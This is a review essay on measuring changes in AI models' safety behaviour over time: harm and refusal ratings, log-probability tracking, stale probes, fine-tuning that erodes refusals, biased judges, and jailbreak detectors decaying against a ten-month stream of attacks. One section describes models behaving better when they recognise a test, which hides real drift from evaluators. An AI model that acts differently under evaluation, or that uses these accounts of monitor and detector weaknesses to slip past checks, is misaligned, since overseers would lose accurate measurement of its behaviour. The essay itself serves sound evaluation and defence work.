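It is also unclear which model produced the August data. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported that GPT-5 came top of the original ranking with 87 points, while Deepseek-R1 scored 22.4. A model whose harmful behaviour outweighed its protective behaviour by ten to one would be unlikely to rank first. The 87 points may belong to the separate version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers developers, rather than the one used in ChatGPT. If someone mixed up the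 two versions when assembling the August data, some of the reversal would reflect a difference between products rather than a change over time. The documented update makes a real change the more likely explanation, but repeating the August test on the August version would provide much better evidence.

API results may not match what people see on ChatGPT's website. In October, ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour averaged 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed a small difference in the other direction, averaging 1.95 through the API and 2.26 on the website. An outsider who tests only the API could therefore measure a change accurately but misjudge its effect on the public.

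### Harm scores and refusal rates across eight models

Comparing successive products is harder because a developer may change its policy on how to refuse. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, to provoke harmful replies. The researchers sent the prompts to four models and later to a successor of each. People rated every reply from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") and marked flat refusals such as "I can't help with that". The table shows shares of all ratings, calculated from the paper's counts.

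| Older and newer model | Flat refusals | At least mildly harmful | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19.2% → 26.6% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 10.7% → 19.1% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 54.9% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 38.6% → 33.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, flat refusals almost disappeared, mildly harmful replies became more common, and the most harmful replies became less common. Whether safety declined depends on which column the reader uses. Ford and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on the GPT models rose from 19% in the first phase to 27% in the second. These figures match the middle column, so replies rated "mildly harmful" apparently counted as successful attacks. If success had required a rating of "very harmful",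 the rate would have fallen.

The researchers argue that harm scores need to be read alongside refusal rates, because a model can get a low harm score simply by declining to answer. Excluding flat refusals, 52% of the ratings of GPT-4o's replies were mildly harmful or worse, compared with 27% for GPT-5. These percentages are not a fair comparison of the two models on the same prompts, however, because GPT-4o refused many of the prompts that GPT-5 answered. Fewer refusals and more mild harm are roughly what one would expect from OpenAI's switch to safe completions in GPT-5.

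A change of raters adds further uncertainty. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, apparently with no overlap, since the paper's analysis of refusals covers 29 raters. A stricter second group could have exaggerated the rise in scores for GPT and Claude, although it should have raised the scores of all four families, and two of them fell. Raters also disagreed most often about whether a reply was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, the distinction that determines whether an attack counts as successful. Having the second group rate some of the older models' replies would have shown how much the groups' standards differed.

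The paper's main text also gives success rates of only 4% to 7% for attacks on GPT-4o, which conflict with its table and rating counts. Those figures would make the apparent decline from GPT-4o to GPT-5 much steeper.

### Checking every hour whether anything has changed

Human ratings are too expensive to repeat every day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test that checks only whether a model has changed. Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities.

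These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, partly because servers process different requests together. The method therefore compares averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in one set of requests, bᵢ is its average in another set, and k is the number of different tokens, the test statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −2.0 and −3.0 on Monday and −1.5, −1.0 and −4.3 on Tuesday. The absolute differences are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, so S is 1.1. To check whether S could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle all the requests into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ by at least as much. In experiments on altered copies of five models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's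 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints, each one model as served by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They repeatedly compared two neighbouring sets of 24 hourly requests and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This threshold is strict, since an S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

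They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. If large changes occurred at random, the 95% upper limit on their rate for those endpoints would be about 0.43 per endpoint per year.

None of this shows whether the models became more or less safe. New hardware can alter the log probabilities without changing refusals. One of the 37 changes probably affected only how the provider's software turned the model's output into text. The method could also miss changes that matter, since removing a separate filter for harmful requests might not affect the reply to "x". Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about suspected changes. Two would not give details and two did not reply.

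The threshold is also poor at detecting gradual change, because each comparison covers neighbouring days. A steady shift of 1.5 in the average log probability over 120 days would be only about 0.01 a day and would never trigger the alarm. Comparing each day with a fixed week at the start would reveal it. This method also doesn't work for many commercial models, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service offering models from many providers, returned log probabilities.

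### Sudden steps and gradual declines

Tests on two dates show how much a model's behaviour changed, but not the rate of change. GPT-4's result on the 2023 jailbreak test fell from 78% in March to 31% in June. An exponential curve through those two points falls by 26% a month and gives 12% for September. A straight line falls by almost 16 percentage points a month and gives −16%, which is impossible. If the drop happened in a single step, the result would stay at 31% until the next update.

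All three fit the data perfectly, and asking more questions on the same two dates would not distinguish them. Here the step is correct, because the researchers compared two fixed versions of the model.

Two tests can also miss a change that is reversed between them. Kirgis and colleagues report that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users so much that OpenAI reversed it after a week. Someone who tested the model in March and June could have found no difference and concluded that it had been stable throughout.

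A tester can tell a sudden change from a gradual one by testing often and knowing when the model was updated. Suppose someone sends 500 probes a week for 26 weeks, during which the failure probability rises from 5% to 10%. If it rises steadily, the average failure rate over any four weeks will be about 0.8 percentage points lower than over the next four. If one update causes the whole rise, the average will be 5 points higher in the four weeks after the update than in the four weeks before. With 2,000 replies in each four-week period, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the two explanations are easy to tell apart.

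A change in behaviour is harder to confirm if the provider doesn't announce the update. The tester then has to search for the biggest jump in the results, and because even a steady series has one, it takes stronger evidence to show that the jump is real. Log probability tracking could date the update without relying on the safety results. But the weekly tests need to be running already, because the provider may have withdrawn the old version by the time the tracking detects the update.

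Some changes in a commercial product may be gradual. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses which model answers each message and is trained continuously on signals such as users' preferences. If the router sent a slightly larger share of harmful requests to a weaker model each week, ChatGPT's failure probability would rise slowly even if the models stayed the same. Many small updates could produce a similar curve. To forecast from such a curve, the tester would have to assume that OpenAI will keep making the same kind of changes.

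### Probe sets that go stale

A probe set only measures change properly if developers don't train on it. The AIM jailbreak in the 2023 study had the most votes on a public website, where OpenAI's staff could also have found it. If they trained GPT-4 to resist that prompt, the fall from 78% to 31% could overstate how much the model improved against jailbreaks in general. The improvement on plain questions suggests that at least some of the change was broader. Chen and colleagues have since published all their prompts and the models' replies, so developers may have trained later models on them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contained them.

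A tester can check whether a developer has trained on published probes by keeping some probes private. Suppose a tester writes 400 probes, publishes a random 200 and keeps the rest. At first, a model fails on 12% of both halves. A year later, its successor fails on 4% of the published probes and 12% of the private ones. Since the split was random, the developer probably trained on the published half. Someone who used only that half would wrongly conclude that the failure probability had fallen by two-thirds.

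Testers have to send private probes to the provider's servers, so the probes don't stay completely private. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could also learn to recognise monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. Using each probe a limited number of times and mixing it with ordinary requests would make monitoring requests harder to recognise.

A probe set can also become too easy. If a model's chance of failing each of 100 probes triples from 0.1% to 0.3% between two dates, both tests will probably find no failures. OpenAI introduced harder safety tests because its earlier ones had become "relatively saturated", meaning models were scoring close to the maximum. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

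Choosing prompts this way gives the next model an advantage. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, but mostly on different ones. A test made only of prompts the older model failed will make the newer model look much safer, even though the two are equally safe across the whole pool. This could explain some of the improvement OpenAI measured between August and October 2025, because it used tests of this kind. A fairer comparison would also include prompts the newer model fails, or draw prompts at random from the whole pool.

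### Keeping a frozen copy of the old model

The most useful safeguard is a frozen copy of the old model, with the same weights and settings as on the first date. On the second date, the tester sends the probes to both models and scores all the replies the same way. Suppose the commercial model's measured failure rate has risen from 5% to 9%, while the frozen copy's has risen from 5% to 7%. The frozen copy hasn't changed, so its 2-point rise must come from the test, perhaps from a stricter grader. If that affected both models equally, only the other 2 points of the commercial model's 4-point rise reflect a change in the model. The tester also has to rule out random variation (see "Retraining at known doses, and the smallest drift a test can detect").

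A frozen copy also lets testers replace stale probes. Suppose a model frozen before the original public probes were published fails on 20% of them and on 20% of a new private set. The two sets are then equally difficult for that model, and it could not have trained on either. If the current model fails on 5% of the public set and 15% of the private set, training on the public probes probably explains much of the fall to 5%, and the fall to 15% is the better estimate of the model's real improvement.

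Outsiders usually depend on the provider to keep an old version available. Testing a dated version is better than testing one whose name ends in "latest", though providers can withdraw dated versions too. OpenAI's published comparisons only partly solve this problem. In its report on an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that it scored the latest versions of earlier models, so the results may differ from those at launch. If an older model's score has changed since launch, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI altered the model or the test.

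If no frozen copy is available, a tester can keep an open-weight model on their own computers and include it in every test. That would reveal a change in the grader or the testing software, but it would be weaker evidence of whether new probes are as difficult for the commercial model as the old ones were. Testers can also save every reply, which costs even less, and have a new grader score the old replies again. This would be possible even for the 2023 study. Rescoring can correct for a change of grader, but it can't show how the old model would have answered questions it wasn't asked.

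## Retraining at known doses, and the smallest drift a test can detect

A tester can easily mistake random variation for a real change in a model. Kaplan measured how much two readings of an unchanged model usually differ, then retrained models on known amounts of harmful material to find the smallest change the test could detect.

The method comes from Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, which tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The drift study applies similar checks to behaviour after fine-tuning, so it measures drift against the amount of retraining rather than elapsed time.

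Kaplan used two small open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The dose was the share of those answers that gave subtly harmful advice instead of correct advice, and it ranged from 0% to 100%. The questions and the amount of training were the same at every dose.

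Three sets of prompts measured the effects. Thirty questions on self-interest tested whether the model would decline resources or powers beyond what its task needed, and 30 on oversight tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions had six wordings. The third set, the only one that measured refusal of harmful requests, contained 35 such requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in one wording each. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified the replies.

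### Pairing, repeating and resampling

Suppose a model fails 10 of 200 questions before an update and 20 after it, a rise of 5 percentage points. If the tester compares only the totals, the standard error of the rise is 2.6 points. If 8 questions failed both times, then 14 results changed, 12 for the worse and 2 for the better, and comparing the results question by question reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. This paired design removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others.

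In the null test, each version of a model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

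A classifier can pass the null test without being accurate. As Kaplan pointed out in the earlier study, the expected difference is zero for any judge, however biased, so even one that labelled replies at random would pass. Retraining at known doses checks whether the test also responds to real changes.

Because the six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, Kaplan resamples whole questions, as Broadwater did with prompts. The software draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, keeps all the wordings of each, and recalculates the drift. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In one comparison, the similarity between wordings tripled the variance, so treating the replies as independent would have made the interval only about 58% as wide as it should have been.

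Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. Rescoring the same 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than making the classifier more consistent. This applies only to random scoring errors, because a classifier can also give the same wrong label every time.

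### The smallest detectable drift

With the usual two-sided 5% test, a measured change counts as detected if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the real drift is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured value will fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the real drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

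For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum ranged from 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. It was 14.7 points when Kaplan compared Qwen's 75% and 0% versions with reasoning on, which implies a standard error of 5.25 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a 5-point drift would take

35 × (14.7/5)² ≈ 300 questions

Detecting a 1-point drift would take about 7,600. In the noisiest comparison, where the smallest detectable drift was 23.3 points, detecting even a 5-point drift would take about 760.

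Suppose a model's refusal rate falls by one percentage point a month and a tester compares the model with the original using the 35 requests. The comparison has about a 21% chance of detecting the decline after six months and a 63% chance after a year. The chance reaches 80% in the fifteenth month. With 300 questions, it would reach 80% after five months.

Fitting a line to monthly test results uses the data better. If the decline is steady and each month's errors are independent, 11 tests over ten months with the 35-question set would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. A sudden drop at one update would violate the assumption of a steady decline.

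Adding questions to a test can't remove every source of error. Kaplan's self-interest readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. A tester who runs the old version on one server and the new version on another could mistake a difference between the servers for drift.

Detecting changes in rare failures also requires large samples. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

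### When a test finds nothing

A comparison that detects no drift may not rule out a large one. Kaplan therefore reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. The confidence level is 90% because the method tests for a rise and a fall separately, each at the 5% level.

With reasoning on, the 90% interval for Qwen's self-interest drift at a 75% dose ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, which bounds the drift at 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the interval at a 25% dose ran from −9.2 to +0.3. The usual test found no drift in either case, but with reasoning off it could have missed a fall of 9 points.

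A bound is most useful if the tester decides beforehand how much drift would matter. In an earlier study, Kaplan set a limit of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the main run, but did not fix the bounds in the drift study before taking the measurements. The 2.9-point bound also leaves out the possible difference between servers, which is about as large.

### Drift that reasoning hides

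The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points relative to each model's 0% version.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

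With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift up to a 75% dose. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the 0% version. A safety test run in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this drop, which would appear if an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

The reasoning setting also changes the shape of the curve. With reasoning off, the drift grows fairly steadily with the dose. With reasoning on, a straight line from 0% to 100% would give a drift of 9 points at a 75% dose, but the measured drift was about 1, so no single slope describes the curve. It is also uncertain where above 75% the drift jumps, because Kaplan trained only one version at each of 90%, 95% and 99%.

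In a separate experiment at a 75% dose, a little reasoning hid most of the drift, which was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, though Kaplan treats that result as exploratory. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the original safety training influence the answer more.

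The way the test handled unfinished replies may have hidden some of the drift. When Qwen used up its token limit before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. Even the 0% version ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions. If the longest chains of reasoning lead to worse answers, discarding them makes the model look safer, a bias known as informative censoring. When the software instead cut reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the drift at a 75% dose was 4.4 points.

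An overall score can also hide drift in a single trait. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the average score of the 100% version fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18.

### What happened to refusals

The 30-point drift concerns self-interest. On the 35 harmful requests, with reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen refused 87% of the time. It refused 79% of the time after fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 62% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The corresponding failure probabilities are 13%, 21% and 38%.

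The fall from 87% to 79% is within the noise for such a small set. With reasoning off, however, the correct-advice versions of Qwen and Llama refused 31 and 19 percentage points less often, respectively, than their unmodified versions. Kaplan did not plan these comparisons in advance, but both falls are large for a training set with no harmful answers.

How much harm followed is unclear, because the study's two scorers give conflicting results. A second AI judge rated one set of replies from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). On the harmful requests, fine-tuning on correct advice lowered Qwen's average rating by only 0.23 with reasoning off, and raised Llama's by 0.46. The fine-tuned models may often have answered instead of refusing, but said little that would help a criminal. If so, the benign fine-tuning reduced refusals much more than it reduced safety.

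The harmful advice did lower the ratings. With reasoning off, Qwen's 75% version scored 1.43 points below its 0% version on the harmful requests. With reasoning on, the difference was zero, so reasoning appears to hide lost refusals as well as greater self-interest.

### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why models lose refusal behaviour under benign training. Many models refuse with almost the same sentence whatever the request. For example, about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". The researchers argue that a stock sentence like this has little connection to the request or to the model's other language, so a model both learns and loses it quickly.

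Researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a reply written for the particular request. The model learned either fixed sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, so learning the fixed refusal looked much like memorising an arbitrary string.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3-8B on 7,473 school maths problems. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the version trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the version trained on tailored replies. The tailored-reply version started higher, but it also kept a larger share of its refusals, about half compared with about a quarter.

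The advantage of tailored replies over fixed refusals depends partly on how one measures the loss of safety. After further training of Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions, harmful replies rose by 30 points in the version with tailored replies and by 26 points in the one with fixed refusals. The tailored version still ended up safer, and it kept 58% of its safe replies, while the fixed-refusal version kept 50%.

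The formula can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how improbable each kind of safety reply was under the original model, and the more probable replies tended to last longer. But the correlation across all the models and kinds of reply was only 0.28. Their models were also safety-trained on just 1,000 harmful requests, so they may have lost their safety behaviour faster than a commercial model would.

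*DataShield* (2026) reports that after benign fine-tuning, Llama3-8B's internal activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones but had shifted towards compliance. This suggests that the model could still recognise a harmful request but had become less likely to refuse it.

### Does a judge's bias cancel?

Kaplan argues that a drift test doesn't need a judge more capable than the model, because any bias cancels if it is the same before and after the change. With s for the judge's sensitivity, u for its false-positive rate and f for the failure probability, the measured failure rate is

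s·f + u·(1 − f)

When f changes from f₁ to f₂, the measured change is

(s − u) × (f₂ − f₁)

If f stays the same, the measured change is zero, so a constant bias can't create drift, but it does make real drift look smaller. With s at 0.8 and u at 0.05, a rise from 10% to 30% is measured as a rise from 12.5% to 27.5%, or 15 points instead of 20. If the noise stays the same, detecting a given real change then takes nearly twice as many questions.

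Kaplan's separate classifier for medical advice, for example, flagged 77% of the harmful answers and none of the correct ones in a check on 200 questions, so it shrinks differences by a factor of 0.77. It flagged 54% of the medical answers from Qwen's 100% version with reasoning off. If its error rates were the same there, about 70% of those answers were harmful. The shrinkage is probably small for harmful requests, since the refuse-or-comply labels matched reviewers' judgements on 71 of 72 replies.

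Judge errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between versions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version of a product raises the share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%. The judge rejects 95% of bad answers from both versions, but it recognises 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one. The measured change is 0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65, or −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline.

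A judge can perform better on one model's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, and its s − u was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Qwen and Gemma are unrelated, and two versions of one model should usually be more alike.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic safety judges with human labels on replies from four models. The judges' accuracy varied with the model and the attack, and on average was only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy refusals that judges usually get right.

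The null test can't detect unequal errors, because it compares a version with itself. Fine-tuning can change a model's style as well as its refusals, and the judge may assess the new style less accurately. Schultzberg recommends that people label samples from both versions, which would reveal whether s or u has changed.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test causes a similar problem. Suppose it recognises a share r of the questions and refuses all of those, but fails on a share f of the rest. Its measured failure rate is (1 − r) × f. If r rises from 15% to 34% after retraining while f rises from 20% to 25%, the measured rate falls slightly, from 17% to 16.5%.

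Kaplan's questions look like tests. AI judges gave them an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Mentions of being tested appeared in the reasoning of the unmodified Qwen and its medical versions on 11% to 15% of questions, compared with 34% after Qwen was fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

Among the 30 self-interest questions, those that looked most like tests drifted as much as the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but the harmful requests looked even more like tests, and the study doesn't report the same check for them.

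Kaplan also placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, without retraining the model. On 75% of questions, Qwen's reasoning then mentioned being tested, and its answers on self-interest showed no detectable drift. Kaplan counts this as evidence that test recognition did not drive the results, but a model that behaved well because it recognised the test would also show no drift. The study did not test models that hide changes on purpose, and it had no real users' questions for comparison.

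### From doses to months

A dose in these experiments is the harmful share of a training set of fixed size. The curve shows the effect of changing the mixture, but not of training for longer or more often. Suppose a business fine-tunes Qwen every month on 6,000 new examples, a quarter of them harmful, and runs it with reasoning off. Kaplan's best estimate for one round is a drift of about 5 points on self-interest. Twelve rounds might cause 56 points of drift if each had the same effect, or far less if later rounds mostly repeated what the model had already learned.

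Estimating a monthly rate would therefore require a record of how much retraining takes place each month and what the examples contain, because the kind of data matters too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

The training settings matter too. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass over a general instruction dataset substantially increased harmful answers. Average harmfulness afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, was more than 12 times Kaplan's, so one pass was not the same amount of retraining in the two studies.

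The maths experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates how to convert a half-life measured in training passes into one measured in months. If refusals fell exponentially over the three passes through the problems, the half-life was 1.6 passes for fixed refusals and 3.0 for tailored replies. A business that made one pass a month would then lose half of its model's fixed refusals in 1.6 months, while one that fine-tuned once and stopped would see no further decline. However, we can't tell whether the fall was exponential from measurements taken only before and after training, just as we can't from tests on two dates.

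Testing the model at many points during training would show the shape of the drift, but running hundreds of questions each time is slow. Someone with access to the weights could use the model's internal activations as a faster screen. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find a direction in the original model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, then measure how closely a modified version's activations still align with it. Across 18 variants of three model families, the resulting score correlated at 0.93 with the share of harmful requests that the model did not comply with. Scoring five Qwen variants took about 9 minutes, excluding some setup work, compared with nearly three hours for the behavioural test.

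The score put 26 of 153 pairs of variants in the wrong order, so it can't replace a test of refusals. Internal readings may also respond to harmless changes. In Kaplan's study, which used a different method, fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice moved its internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content afterwards did. The correct advice did not make the model's answers on self-interest worse.

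Applying any of these results to a commercial model requires extrapolation, because Kaplan tested no provider updates. Outsiders rarely know what training went into an update, so they can't use a dose curve to estimate how much the next one will change the model's behaviour.

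## Ten months of jailbreak prompts against a fixed detector

Even when a provider leaves its defences unchanged, they can become less effective as attackers move on to new jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this happened to one defence.

The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as a detector that reads each request before the chat model does and decides whether it contains a jailbreak. Their results measure how well the detector catches jailbreaks, but don't show whether any chat model became more willing to answer harmful requests. A jailbreak that gets past the detector can still fail, because the chat model may refuse it. Of the jailbreaks that a regularly retrained version missed, 43% produced no harmful answer.

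### From 0.2% missed to 5.5%

The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from late February to late December 2023. The jailbreaks are general-purpose, so a user can combine each one with any harmful request. The researchers trained the detector on the first month and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

Both figures are for a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. When the threshold was loosened to allow 1%, the detector missed only 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. The measured speed of decline therefore depends partly on how many false alarms a provider will accept.

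The percentages also come from small counts. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is about 21 misses and 0.2% is about one. If the detector missed one of 390, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to 1.4%. The 21 later misses may not be independent, because the dataset repeats a limited number of prompts and one unfamiliar prompt could account for many of them. Piet and colleagues trained the detector ten times to estimate the random variation in its average miss rate over the whole period, which was 4.2%, give or take 2 points, but the last-month figure comes from a single run.

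The threshold is uncertain too. In a month with about 2,000 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means two false flags. If the researchers set the threshold separately for the last month, it would have depended on just two harmless requests that looked unusually suspicious. A provider has to choose its threshold in advance. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one kind of harmless traffic may give a different false-positive rate on another.

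It is also unclear which harmless requests the detector was trained on in its first month. The harmless requests come from WildChat, the collection of volunteered ChatGPT conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that collection began on 9 April 2023, which is six weeks after the first jailbreaks in the dataset.

### A simulated stream of attacks

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts for 76 prompts from archived copies of the site. For each day of the simulation, they drew ten prompts at random and attached a different harmful request to each.

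Each draw was equally likely to represent a novice or an experienced user. Novices chose prompts in proportion to their total votes, and experienced users chose them in proportion to how fast each prompt was gaining votes. The even split is an assumption that directly affects the result.

Suppose the site lists two prompts. An old favourite has 900 votes and gains one a day, while a newcomer has 100 votes and gains nine a day. Novices pick the newcomer 10% of the time and experienced users pick it 90% of the time. If the detector catches every use of the old favourite but misses 10% of uses of the newcomer, the miss rate depends on who is attacking:

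- with 90% novices, 1.8%
- with an even split, 5%
- with 10% novices, 8.2%

The detector and the prompts are the same in all three cases. Piet and colleagues did not report results for other splits, so we can't tell how much their 5.5% would change.

The simulation also treats a prompt as unknown until its "peak day", the day it received the most net votes. A prompt posted in March could therefore enter the stream months later as if it were new, although real attackers could have used it since March. This probably makes the later months harder for the detector, because it keeps some early prompts out of the training data.

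The site may also have changed little in the second half of the year. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the simulated change from June onwards came from votes shifting among prompts already on the site.

Most of the other 900 or so jailbreaks are real prompts that Shen and colleagues had gathered from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Piet and colleagues relabelled that collection by hand and discarded well over half of it, mainly because the prompts served only one purpose or were not jailbreaks. The remaining prompts have real dates, which show when someone posted each prompt but not how often people used it.

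Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online, which gives some support for simulating attacks as repeated copies. But the popularity ranking of jailbreaks depends on whether one counts appearances or users. The most frequent jailbreak appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, while the next appeared 2,337 times from 531 users. Votes on a website can't show which of these rankings a provider would see in its own traffic.

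The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. The prompts changed with fashion and as people tried to get past ChatGPT, but nobody was trying to beat this classifier. Attackers who tested their prompts against it might find gaps much sooner (see "Red-team hours as a measure of how long safeguards hold").

### Extending the curve to month 18

Suppose a provider accepts both figures and wants to estimate the same detector's miss rate nine months later, in month 18. The simplest forecast is linear: the miss rate rose by 5.3 points in nine months, so another nine months would bring it to 10.8%.

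A straight line fitted to the miss rate eventually passes 100%, so analysts often work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keep a probability between 0 and 1. The log-odds rose by 3.37 in nine months, from −6.21 (a miss rate of 0.2%) to −2.84 (5.5%). Another rise of 3.37 over the next nine months would bring them to 0.52, or a miss rate of 63%. An exponential curve, which multiplies the miss rate by 27.5 every nine months, would give an impossible 151%.

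| Curve through both figures | Missed at month 4.5 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Half missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.9% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 11% | month 85 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 1.1% | 5.5% | 15% | 63% | month 17 |
| Exponential growth in misses | 1.0% | 5.5% | 17% | over 100% | month 15 |

Under the three curves, the detector would reach the point of missing half of all jailbreaks between 15 months and seven years after the start. If the share of jailbreaks caught were modelled as falling exponentially, instead of the share missed as rising exponentially, the detector would miss only 10.5% at month 18.

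The log-odds forecast is also sensitive to the starting rate, which is based on about one miss. If the true starting rate was 1% instead of 0.2%, which the data do not rule out, the log-odds forecast for month 18 falls from 63% to 25%, while the straight-line forecast hardly changes.

Measurements between the two endpoints would help test the straight line, which at month 4.5 predicts nearly three times as many misses as the other two curves in the table. But those two curves are almost identical until month 9, so even perfect data from the study period would barely distinguish them, although one forecasts 63% and the other more than 100%.

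The average miss rate for the whole period, 4.2%, suggests that the rate rose early and then slowed down. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly, the straight line would give an average of 2.9% and the two accelerating curves would give 1.6%. If the rise did slow, all three forecasts are too high. This is weak evidence, because the average has a margin of 2 points and the last month rests on a single run, but it does count against the most alarming curves. Piet and colleagues plotted the miss rate in 28-day windows, and fitting all of those windows would be a better test.

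### Retraining on the detector's own labels

A provider can retrain its detector instead of leaving it fixed for nine months, but having people label every request each week would be too expensive. Piet and colleagues therefore tried self-training. Each week, they had the current detector label all the new requests, added these to the training data as if every label were correct, retrained the detector and used it for the following week.

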